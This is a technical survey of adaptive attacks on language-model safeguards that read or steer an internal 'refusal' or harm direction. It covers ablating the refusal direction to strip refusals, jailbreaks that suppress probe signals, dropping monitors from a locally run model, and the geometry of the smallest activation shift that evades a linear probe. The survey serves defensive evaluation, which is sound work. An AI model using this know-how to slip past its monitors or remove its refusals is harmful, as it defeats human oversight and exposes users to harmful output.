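# Adaptive attacks on defences that rely on a known internal direction of a language model

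## Internal directions, the defences built on them, and the attackers they face

Companies that offer large language models as chat assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. Users keep finding phrasings that get past this training, called jailbreaks, so developers add further safeguards. Many of these check only text, but some use the long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes a request. Certain properties of the request, such as whether it is harmful, seem to vary along one line through the space of those numbers, which researchers call a direction. A safeguard can raise an alarm based on how far along the direction a request lies, or it can change the model's behaviour by shifting the numbers along that direction.

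Defences of this kind add little computation, since the model already computes the numbers they use, but it is unclear how well they withstand attackers who know about them. An oblivious attack is made without knowing that a defence exists, while an adaptive attack is designed to defeat a defence the attacker knows about. A defence that stops oblivious attacks may still fail against adaptive ones, and a defence that relies on a single direction gives an adaptive attacker an unusually specific target.

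### Activations and directions

The models discussed here are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The chat models below have between 18 and 80 layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, an ordered list of often several thousand numbers. Each layer adds something to the vector, drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens, and passes the sum on. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. Because activations draw on earlier tokens, those at the end of a request carry information about the whole request.

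A direction is itself a vector in this space. On a widely held hypothesis, models represent many concepts, among them truth, sentiment and topic, as directions, so that an activation lies further along the direction the more strongly the concept is present. The simplest way to find one is the difference in means. An experimenter runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, records the activations at the same layer and token position, averages each set and subtracts:

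r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Suppose activations had only two entries and averaged (5, 5) for harmful requests and (2, 1) for harmless ones. The difference between the averages is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so scaling r to length 1 makes it (0.6, 0.8). The dot product x·r (multiply matching entries and add up) then measures how far a new activation x lies along the direction. For x = (4, 3), it is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8.

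A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w a vector of weights and b a constant, and it flags the request when the score exceeds a threshold. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −4.5, a score of zero falls midway between the two averages. The activation (4, 3) scores 0.3 and, at a threshold of zero, earns a flag. Developers often fit w to labelled examples and do not use the difference in means at all, but any linear probe reads one direction, w, and ignores whatever lies at right angles to it.

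Steering means adding a direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs: x' = x + m·r, where the number m sets the strength and the sign. Directional ablation removes the component along the direction altogether. With r scaled to length 1,

x' = x − (x·r)r

which turns (4, 3) into (1.12, −0.84). The new activation has a dot product of zero with r and keeps everything at right angles to it. Subtraction by steering shifts every activation by the same amount, including those of harmless requests that had little to remove. Ablation takes away only as much as is there.

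### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) introduced the claim that a single direction controls refusal across many models, and supported it with experiments. Earlier researchers had already extracted directions for harmfulness from contrasting prompts. The experiments relied on full access to the weights and activations of 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

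For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and computed the difference between the mean activations of the two sets at every layer, at the positions of the formatting tokens that follow the user's text. They chose among the resulting vectors using a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, keeping the one that most suppressed refusal when ablated, provided that it also induced refusal when added and left behaviour on harmless requests nearly unchanged. A vector that separated the two sets of prompts without affecting refusal would therefore not have been selected.

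They then ran two tests on fresh requests. The unmodified models refused almost all of 100 harmful requests, and ablating the direction sharply reduced refusal. For Llama 3 8B, the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 0.95 to 0.01, and the share that a separate classifier judged safe fell from 0.97 to 0.15. On 100 harmless requests, adding the direction made the models refuse. When asked for three benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B declined because it said yoga could be dangerous. After ablation, scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly stayed within the margin of error, except in Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, dropped in every model.

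Arditi and colleagues present their work as an existence proof. Their extraction method relies on rules of thumb, and they did not test the largest models or proprietary ones. They also leave open what the direction means. The name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, but the vector might equally represent "harm" or "danger". The finding does not settle whether refusal has only one direction. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) complicates that picture by splitting refusal into components for different categories of request.

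Newer work supports the claim that moving a model's activations along its refusal direction changes whether it refuses. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports an experiment on eight models in which inserted wording had raised the refusal rate. Pushing the activations back along each model's own refusal direction undid between 41% and 92% of that rise, and pushing them forward on the original text caused new refusals. A large enough push in any direction can disturb a model, but random directions of the same length changed the refusal rate by at most 0.02.

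### Directions that correlate and directions that cause

A direction can separate harmful from harmless requests very well without affecting how the model responds to them. For example, if the harmful requests in a test set happened to be longer than the harmless ones, a direction for length would separate them. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) distinguishes scoring activations along a direction, which measures whether harmfulness can be decoded from them, from adding or removing the direction, which tests whether it changes refusal.

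Language models can represent harmfulness separately from refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) extracted a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the last formatting token after it, in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Steering with either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, refusal rates reached up to 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. On Llama 2, the two directions were close to right angles, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 (0 means right angles and 1 means the same direction).

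To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a given request could cause harm. For harmless requests, where the correct answer was "No", steering along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer to "Yes", but steering along the refusal direction generally left it unchanged. This suggests that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction makes the model more inclined to say no.

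*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also found the two signals nearly at right angles in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model (cosine 0.16). The effect of steering along the harm direction has been harder to reproduce. In the same study, steering flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B, but an initial 23% in Llama 3.1 8B disappeared in a comparison with random directions of matched size. The study's evidence that this steering flips a model's judgements therefore comes only from Qwen.

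Steering works only if the direction causally affects the model's behaviour, whereas a monitor needs only a correlation that survives an attacker's changes to the request. When Arditi and colleagues appended a string that defeated refusal in Qwen 1.8B to harmful requests, the activations' alignment with the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless requests. They studied only one string on one model, but if jailbreaks commonly work by suppressing this signal, a monitor that reads the refusal direction will tend to miss exactly the requests that get through. Zhao and colleagues found that several kinds of jailbreak suppressed the refusal signal and often left the harmfulness signal high, although persuasive rewording sometimes lowered both.

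### Reading the model and changing it

There are two kinds of defence built on a direction. Monitors are probes or other classifiers that observe a running model and flag or block traffic without changing the model's computation. The other kind alters the model along the direction, either by steering it at run time or by training it further, which changes its weights.

Latent Guard, a monitor proposed by Zhao and colleagues, is a simple example of a defence that reads a model's activations. At each layer, it compares the activation at the end of the user's instruction with the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions, and it flags the request if the activation is closer to the harmful averages overall. It needed 100 examples of each kind. Zhao and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate language model trained to classify unsafe text, on requests that had already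 jailbroken the underlying model. On persuasive rewordings that had succeeded against Qwen2, Latent Guard caught 75% and Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. On jailbreak templates that had succeeded against the same model, Latent Guard caught 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4%. The attacks targeted the model's refusal and did not account for Latent Guard, so these figures describe only oblivious attackers.

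Steering a model towards one trait can also change another, so the defender has to consider side effects as well as evasion. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits with no explicit link to refusal. They then measured how often harmful requests drew unsafe answers, either alone or combined with simple known jailbreaks that had not been adapted to the steering. Depending on the trait, this success rate rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. In every model but the smallest, vectors that pointed against the refusal direction tended to raise the success rate, and vectors that pointed with it tended to lower the rate. A vector aligned with the refusal direction also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

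### What the attacker knows

Any claim that a defence works depends on assumptions about the attacker, known as the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides these into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, of which knowledge matters most here. The standard terms for levels of knowledge come from image classification, where *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors of manipulated images against attackers with zero, limited and perfect knowledge. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses black-box, grey-box and white-box for roughly the same range. For defences built on an internal direction, it is useful to distinguish four levels of knowledge.

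| Level | What the attacker has | Nearest established term |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Access to the model, no knowledge of the defence | Zero knowledge |
| Aware of the defence | Knowledge of the type of defence and how its builders trained it, without its parameters | Limited knowledge, grey-box |
| Able to query its decisions | The chance to submit requests and see which ones the defence stops | Black-box with queries |
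| White-box | Weights, activations, direction and threshold | Perfect knowledge |

The two middle levels often overlap, and neither is always stronger than the other. An attacker who knows how the defence works can build a copy, attack it and hope that the same attack works on the original. NIST lists such transfer among the established methods for attackers without inside access. An attacker who can only submit requests learns more from each attempt if the system returns a score than if it only blocks or answers. Even with such yes-or-no responses, NIST reports that recent techniques against image classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That number does not apply directly to language models, where the attacker has to change words while keeping their meaning. A monitor that quietly logs a request for later review reveals less to the attacker than one that blocks it immediately.

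A company that keeps its weights secret still has two reasons to test its defences against white-box attackers. First, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse does not hold. Second, under Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography, defenders should assume that the enemy knows how the system works and rest security on a small secret such as a key. Carlini and colleagues add that the defender must be able to replace this secret easily, and that nobody should be able to extract it by querying the system. A direction meets neither requirement well. The defender can train a new probe quickly, but the new probe reads the same property in the same model, so its direction will probably be similar. Every visible decision of the monitor also depends on the direction and therefore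 reveals something about it.

White-box results can also overstate the danger to a closed system, because they give an upper bound on the damage and do not predict what ordinary attackers will do. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that was uncertain about roughly 4,600 cases, 100 of which were deliberate evasions. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. A developer therefore needs the white-box figure to know the worst case and tests at lower levels of access to estimate the likely one.

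An attacker who has the weights and runs the model on their own machine can leave out a monitor or a steering step, because each is separate code that runs beside the model. Arditi and colleagues make the same point about the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's text, which such an attacker can also drop. With the refusal direction removed, Llama 2 7B complied with 22.6% of 159 harmful requests when its default system prompt was present and 79.9% when it was absent. Only changes to the weights are included in every copy of the model, and the same study shows that an attacker can edit the weights too.

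In an intermediate case, a provider lets customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) but continues to run it. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply, but their harmfulness signal on such requests barely changed, so Latent Guard would still have flagged the requests. This gives some protection to a provider who keeps control of the monitor, but none against someone who has downloaded the model. Zhao and colleagues also did not train the models to evade the monitor.

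### Measuring attacks and alarms

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden behaviour. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The model gives a forbidden answer to 30 of the 100, so the attack success rate is 30%. The monitor flags 80 of the 100, a recall of 80%, and 99 of the 9,900 harmless requests, a false positive rate of 1%. Harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, so more than half of the 179 alarms are false even at this low rate.

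An attack achieves joint success when the model answers a harmful request and the monitor misses it. We can't calculate how often this happened from these rates alone. The monitor missed 20 harmful requests and the model answered 30, so the number in both groups could be anywhere from 0 to 20, depending on whether the phrasings that defeat refusal also defeat the monitor. An adaptive attacker tries to make this overlap as large as possible.

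Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent users, so a recall figure is not very informative without its false positive rate. In one case, Carlini and Wagner found that a detector had to flag 40% of genuine photographs to catch 70% of the manipulated ones. In the example above, a 40% false positive rate would stop 3,960 harmless requests.

Measured attack success also depends on who or what judges the answers. In the Llama 3 8B result, 1% of answers contained a refusal phrase after ablation, but the classifier still labelled 15% safe. Some answers neither refuse nor do harm, for example because their instructions would not work, and a count of missing refusals would score them as successful attacks. Automated judges also make mistakes. In a human audit of 600 examples, the judge used in *Low-Resource Safety Failures* agreed with people 92.5% of the time. It mislabelled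 non-refusals as refusals more often than the reverse, which would make attacks look less successful than they were.

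## Why a defence must be tested by an attacker who knows it

A developer who deploys a monitor or a steering step fixes its direction and threshold, usually until the next update. Attackers can then send a request, see whether it gets through and reword it, and anyone who finds a phrasing that works can reuse it or pass it on. The developer's earlier tests use known jailbreaks, which people wrote against models without this defence and so had no reason to design to avoid it.

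Suppose a developer collects 1,000 known jailbreaks and trains a probe that catches 990 of them. The probe's 1% miss rate is a fair forecast for later jailbreaks only if they resemble the ones collected. They probably won't, because users drop the phrasings that fail and copy the ones that succeed. Old data are a less reliable guide here than in most uses of machine learning, because an opponent chooses the new data.

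Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, say that security against oblivious attacks, in which the attacker is unaware of the defence, is not useful. They examined two defences for image classifiers, one of which was originally tested only against oblivious attacks. Using existing techniques aimed at the defended models, they cut the accuracy of both to 0%. They explain that Carlini and Wagner had introduced the oblivious attacker to show that some defences fail even against an extremely weak opponent. An oblivious test is therefore informative mainly when the defence fails it.

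However many adaptive attacks a defence withstands, another may still succeed, and one success is enough to show that the defence can be bypassed. The best evidence a developer can offer is that skilled people who knew the design tried hard to defeat it and failed.

### Whether secrecy helps

Kerckhoffs' principle, that a system should stay safe even when the enemy knows its design, passed from cryptography into computing. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included "open design" among eight principles for protecting information in computers (reproduced in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). They argued that reviewers could examine an openly designed mechanism without weakening it, and that sceptical users could check that it suited their needs. They also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret. Secrecy is especially unrealistic for open-weight models, because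 anyone with the weights can probably use the published method of Arditi and colleagues to find a direction close to the defender's.

A footnote in the same paper gives the main objection. Some people, especially those used to military security, agree that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance but would still keep its design secret, because secrecy makes breaking in harder and, above all, raises the risk of getting caught. Both points apply to a chat service with a monitor. An attacker who doesn't know what the monitor reads has to find out by trying, and the provider may log each attempt or close the account. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) adds that most attackers are not sophisticated. Copy protection, for example, often relies on users not knowing where to look for a key that a skilled attacker would find easily.

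Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity" And What They Mean for Transparent AI*, concede that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. They object to secrecy as the main protection, because a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, and the system's owner may feel safer than they should. Secrecy may also keep away people who would report flaws. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model this last effect mathematically. In their model, well-meaning and malicious hackers choose which systems to examine, and closed systems take more effort to examine than open ones. Malicious hackers tend to gain more from finding a flaw, so the extra effort deters them less, and they are more likely to be the first to find the flaws in a closed system.

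The result assumes that there are enough hackers and that at least some well-meaning ones can examine open systems for free. It also assumes that the owner can fix a reported flaw, which may not be true of a defence built on a direction, because a retrained probe may keep the old one's weakness. The result therefore supports publishing a probe less strongly than it supports publishing ordinary software.

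A developer can keep the direction secret from the public and still give it to the testers. Testers who don't have it can't tell how much of the protection depends on secrecy, and nobody knows how long the direction will stay secret.

### Ten detectors of manipulated images

Image classifiers have the longest record of such tests. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers struggled to make classifiers label these images correctly, and several groups built detectors to reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner reviewed ten detectors from seven papers, and attackers with full knowledge of the detectors defeated every one. Five added no robustness, three added a little and two helped only on simple datasets. Six were also much weaker than their authors believed, even against attackers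 who did not know a detector was in use.

The original evaluations had often used weak attacks, or had used only MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. One group had based a detector on a real statistical difference between natural and altered digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the borders of the images, where natural MNIST digits almost always have pixels of exactly zero and altered ones have slightly higher values. The difference was specific to MNIST and disappeared on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

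Some of the detectors read the network's hidden layers and are forerunners of today's activation probes. One of these, a small network trained on intermediate activations, caught 99% of altered images from weak attacks. Against a stronger attack by someone unaware of the detector, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of natural images. An attacker who knew its parameters defeated it completely. Carlini and Wagner then tested an attacker who had only a copy of the detector, trained on a separate half of the data. Images that fooled the copy also fooled the original 84% of the time, or 98% with somewhat larger changes that were still invisible.

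Another of these detectors was more like a linear probe. It applied a linear classifier to a compressed version of the activations at each of several layers, and rejected an image if any of the classifiers did. The first classifier was originally reported to catch 80% of altered images with no false positives. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on CIFAR-10, with a stronger oblivious attack, it caught 56% of altered images and flagged 40% of natural ones. Together, the classifiers flagged 98% of natural images.

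The detector that held up best randomly switched off parts of the network and checked whether the answer stayed the same. It could still detect 60% of the images altered by Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. After working out why that attack had failed, they revised it and succeeded 98% of the time, although on CIFAR-10 the revised attack needed changes about five times as large as on an undefended network. They considered this the only detector of the ten that was not completely broken. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

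### Gradient masking

Many attacks on image classifiers use a gradient, the slope of a score with respect to the input, to find the small changes that lower the score fastest. A defence masks gradients if it makes them useless to such attacks without removing the inputs that defeat it.

Suppose a detector's score depends on a single number x, which an attacker can set anywhere from 0 to 10:

s(x) = 1 − x/10

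The detector blocks any input that scores above 0.5, so it blocks the input at x = 2, where the score is 0.8. An attacker who knows the slope is −0.1 can lower the score by raising x, and the input gets through once x passes 5.

Now the defender rounds the score to 1 when s(x) is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. The slope is zero at x = 2 and everywhere else except at the jump at x = 5, where no slope exists. A program that follows the slope never moves, so the tester records a failed attack. But x = 6 still gets through, and a few random guesses would find a value that works. A monitor that shows users only whether it blocked a request has the same step-shaped response, even if its probe computes a smooth score.

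*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were claimed without formal proof to be robust against white-box attackers. Seven of them depended on gradient masking. The paper's attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially, succeeding against it 45% of the time.

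The researchers who proposed these defences had considered informed attackers but underestimated them. One group turned each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, much like the rounded score above, and designed its own attack for the result. The model kept 50% accuracy under that attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0% with changes no larger. A second group resized and padded each image at random, and wrote that an attack covering many more of the random choices would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried one out, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%. A third group, which cleaned up images before classifying them, dismissed a direct attack because it required too much computation and because the gradient faded along the way. The group had claimed 46% accuracy, but a direct attack using an approximate gradient reduced it to 9%.

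The other two defences performed about as well as their authors had claimed. Both used adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and train the model to label them correctly. One kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while four of the masked defences kept between 0% and 9% under the same limit on the size of the attacker's changes. The other kept 15% when the attacker was limited to smaller changes, close to the 16% its authors had claimed.

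Athalye and colleagues list signs that a defence may be masking gradients. One is that a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, which should not happen because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Others are that random search finds successful inputs that a gradient attack misses, and that the success rate stays below 100% even when the attacker can change an image without limit. The first sign was already present in the original results for the defence that rewrote pixel values. When combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported accuracy of 80% against the paper's own white-box attack, but only 67% against adversarial examples made for a different model.

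### Counting the worst attack on each input

A tester who runs several attacks has to combine the results, and the choice of method can make the same defence look strong or weak. Let f(a(x)) equal 1 if the defence holds when an attacker uses attack a on input x, and 0 if it fails. Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the worst attack for each input and then averaging over inputs:

robustness = mean over x of [ min over a of f(a(x)) ]

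Testers often report the result of the single strongest attack instead, which is min over a of [ mean over x of f(a(x)) ]. In the invented example below, a tester tries three attacks on four requests.

| Request | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

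Averaged over all three attacks, the defence appears to hold 67% of the time. Against C, the strongest single attack, it holds 50% of the time. The recommended formula gives 25%, because the defence holds against all three attacks only on request 4. C fails on request 2, but an attacker can get an answer by using B. Adding a weak attack to the test raises the plain average but can never raise the recommended figure. Carlini and colleagues note that in practice the strongest single attack often comes close to the worst case for each input. They still prefer the per-input figure, partly because it prevents inconclusive comparisons in which each of two defences looks better against a different attack.

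### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive tests

Researchers responded to these failures by testing more carefully. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences whose authors tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr's team chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and attacked them with full knowledge of each model and defence. They defeated all thirteen, and in most cases reduced accuracy to that of an undefended model. The researchers who proposed twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those who proposed the other did not reply.

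Almost all of these authors had trusted their defence because it had withstood an adaptive attack. Many had taken an attack designed for an earlier defence and run it without adapting it to their own. Others had given their attack a goal that it could have fully met without fooling the model. Tramèr and colleagues consistently succeeded with simpler attacks than these authors had tried. One of the thirteen defences masked gradients on purpose, although Athalye and colleagues had shown two years earlier that this gives little protection.

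Several of the other defences tried to detect adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues found a weakness common to many such detectors. An altered image could get past them if its activations at an inner layer matched those of an ordinary image from another class. A detector that reads activations is no safer, because the attacker can optimise the image directly to produce matching activations.

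No single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated. They do not claim that the ideas behind the defences are worthless. Some versions may help, but it would take stronger tests to show it. Tramèr and colleagues also chose the defences for variety, so we cannot infer the failure rate of defences in general from thirteen failures out of thirteen.

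### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested twelve defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for another user. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and 71% of the time against one detector.

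The attackers' knowledge varied by defence. Against the separate text classifiers, for instance, an automated attacker could see the classifier's confidence score as well as its decision. The team checked successful attacks by hand to make sure that the attacks had not merely exploited errors in how they were scored. The team generally followed each original paper's test procedure, so the resulting figures cannot be used to rank the defences.

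As with earlier defences for images, the developers had mostly tested against fixed collections of old attacks or run general-purpose attack programs with little computing power. For one defence, MELON, Nasr and colleagues also measured how much knowing the design helped attackers. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden substitute task and compares the two runs. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time without explicit knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time when they knew exactly how it worked, so secrecy gave some protection but did not stop most attacks.

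Only one of the twelve, Circuit Breakers, works on the model's internal representations. It trains the model to divert its activations away from harmful output. The attack success rate against it reached 100% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. This shows that attackers can defeat a defence inside the model by changing only the text they send. It is only indirect evidence about defences built on a known direction, because Circuit Breakers does not depend on a single chosen direction.

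### How far the comparison with images holds

Adaptive testing is needed because the developer commits to a defence first and the attacker then responds to it. This order is the same for images and text, and the mistakes in testing are similar too. Nasr and colleagues compare language models trained on a fixed set of attacks to early image classifiers trained on weak attacks. New attacks soon defeated those classifiers.

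The attacks differ more between images and text. A pixel can change by a tiny amount, so an attacker can follow a gradient smoothly from one image to a slightly different one. Text consists of separate tokens, and replacing one word can change a model's behaviour abruptly. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable. A failed gradient attack is therefore weak evidence of safety even when the defence does not mask gradients, because the attack might have failed on an undefended model too.

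People also matter more as attackers against language models than against image classifiers, where simple programs found adversarial examples far better than any person could. In a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants, people defeated every defence they faced. On a subset of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. Testing a language model therefore takes skilled people as well as computing power, and the result depends partly on which people do the testing.

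Image researchers could also state precisely what an attacker was allowed to do. A typical claim was that a model kept a certain accuracy as long as no pixel changed by more than a set amount. Text has no comparable limit. An attacker can rewrite a request entirely, spread it over several messages or present it as fiction, as long as the answer is still useful. A developer can't list every rewording, so a robustness claim for a language model covers a much less definite set of attacks than one for an image classifier.

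Success is also harder to define for attacks on language models than for attacks on image classifiers. An image attack succeeds when the label changes, which a program can check. If someone rewords a harmful request until it is harmless, it will get past a monitor, but the attacker gains nothing from the answer. Testers therefore have to confirm that the answer still serves the original purpose, and the models they often use to judge this can also be manipulated.

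Adversarial training, the defence with the best record on images, may be harder to apply to language models. According to Nasr and colleagues, it gave meaningful robustness only when developers searched for new attacks throughout the training. Automated attacks on text are slow and need a lot of computation, so running a strong one at every training step would take far more computation than it does for images.

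These differences can also work in a defender's favour. An attacker who sends text to a model cannot set its activations directly. If they know the direction, they know which quantity to change, but they still have to find words that change it and keep the meaning of the request.

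## The geometry of a single linear check and what knowing it is worth

An attacker who knows a probe's direction knows which quantity to lower. The benefit of this knowledge is easiest to calculate for an attacker who can shift the model's activations directly and wants the shortest shift that evades the probe. Simple geometry gives exact answers in that case. The answers need correcting for chat users, who can only change activations through text and so have much less precise control over them.

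### One flat boundary

A linear probe flags an activation h when w·h + b exceeds the threshold. The activations that score exactly at the threshold form a flat boundary, and the probe flags every activation on one side of it and none on the other. The boundary is a line if activations have two entries, a plane if they have three, and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent, if they have thousands.

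The attacker wants the model to carry out the forbidden behaviour while the score stays at or below the threshold. The limit on the score is a single inequality. If activations have 4,096 entries, this inequality restricts movement along one direction and leaves the attacker free to move any distance along the 4,095 directions perpendicular to it.

Because the boundary is flat, the same direction works for every input. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) notes that a linear classifier with two balanced classes has one direction that can change its output on every input, although a single fixed shift can do so on only half of them. The other half would have to move the opposite way. This limit does not protect a monitor, because an attacker only wants to move harmful requests to the harmless side. A long enough shift along w does that for every request the probe flags.

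The shortest shift that works runs straight at the boundary, against w. Its length, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, show for linear classifiers in general, is the distance from the activation to the boundary:

shortest shift = (score − threshold) / length of w

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) states the same formula as a lemma. The earlier probe, with w = (0.6, 0.8), b = −4.5 and a threshold of zero, gives the activation (3.5, 5) a score of 1.6. Since w has length 1, the shortest shift that reaches the threshold also has length 1.6. This shift subtracts (0.96, 1.28) from the activation and gives (2.54, 3.72), which scores exactly zero and passes.

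Dividing by the length of w matters because the scale of the score is arbitrary. If the developer multiplied w and b by ten, the same activation would score 16, but the boundary would not move and a shift of 1.6 would still be enough. Lowering the threshold does move the boundary. If w has length 1, lowering the threshold by one unit adds one unit to the shift the attacker needs, but the probe also flags more harmless requests.

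### What knowing the direction saves

An attacker who doesn't know w might push in a random direction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that crossing a flat boundary in d dimensions this way takes a shift about √d times as long as the shortest one. Almost every random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to w, so little of the movement is along w. With 4,096 dimensions √d is 64, and the shift grows from 1.6 to roughly 100. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the theorem's constants are loose for a single random direction. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives the example of a linear classifier with 2,500 dimensions that withstood random noise at least 15 times as large as the worst-case shift.

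Few attackers would guess blindly. Someone with the model's weights can train their own probe, and its direction v will probably resemble w. If the cosine similarity between v and w is c, each unit of movement against v lowers the score by c, so the required shift has length 1.6/c. That is 1.78 at a cosine of 0.9 and 3.2 at 0.5. Rough knowledge of the direction is therefore nearly as useful as exact knowledge. The same calculation applies when a developer replaces a leaked probe with a retrained one. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.9 and the margin is the same, an attacker who keeps using the old direction needs a shift only 11% longer.

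### When the behaviour depends on what the probe reads

A shift against w may also destroy what the attacker came for. Suppose the harmful answer depends on a second direction u, so that the attacker must leave the activation's component along u untouched. Let θ be the angle between w and u. We can split w into a part along u, of length cos θ, and a part at right angles to u, of length sin θ. The attacker can use only the second part, and each unit of movement along it lowers the score by sin θ. The shortest permitted shift is then

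1.6 / sin θ

| Cosine between w and u | Shortest shift |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.85 |
| 0.9 | 3.67 |
| 0.99 | 11.34 |

The required shift stays small until the two directions almost coincide. Even a cosine of 0.9, a strong correlation by most standards, only slightly more than doubles it. At a cosine of exactly 1 no shift works, because any movement that lowers the score reduces the behaviour by the same amount.

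A probe is therefore hard to evade when it detects something the harmful behaviour depends on. Accuracy on test data is weak evidence of this, since a probe can score well by detecting something incidental, such as blunt wording, which an attacker can change without losing the harmful behaviour.

### Several checks at once

A developer can also add more probes. Suppose k probes read directions at right angles to one another, and a request exceeds each threshold by the same margin m. The attacker has to move the request m along each direction, so by Pythagoras' theorem the whole shift has length m√k. With m = 1.6, the shift is 2.26 for two probes, 3.2 for four and 16 for a hundred. The shift grows more slowly than the number of probes, and each probe adds its own false alarms, as happened with the image detector that combined several linear classifiers.

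Probes whose directions overlap add less. For two probes with cosine c, the shortest shift runs midway between the two directions, so each step counts towards both, and its length is

m × √(2 / (1 + c))

At c = 0.5 this gives 1.85, compared with 1.6 for one probe. At c = 1 the second probe adds nothing.

Some models contain safety-related directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) estimated separate directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use in a Qwen model and a Llama model. The cosine between the two directions stayed near zero through most layers. Unstable estimates could also produce a cosine near zero, but a stability check gave similarities of up to 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama, about 50 times what random directions would give.

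These two directions would not necessarily make an attack harder, however, because the √k rule assumes that every probe flags the same request. If a request asks for harmful text and involves no tools, only the first probe flags it, and the attacker still has only one inequality to satisfy. Separate probes for separate risks mainly help a developer catch more kinds of harm.

### Why refusal is a poor thing to monitor

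A monitor that reads the refusal direction gives the attacker an easier problem than any in the table, because lowering the refusal signal also makes the model comply, which is what the attacker wants. In the toy example, w now points directly away from compliance, so the shift of 1.6 that evades the probe also moves the activation 1.6 towards compliance.

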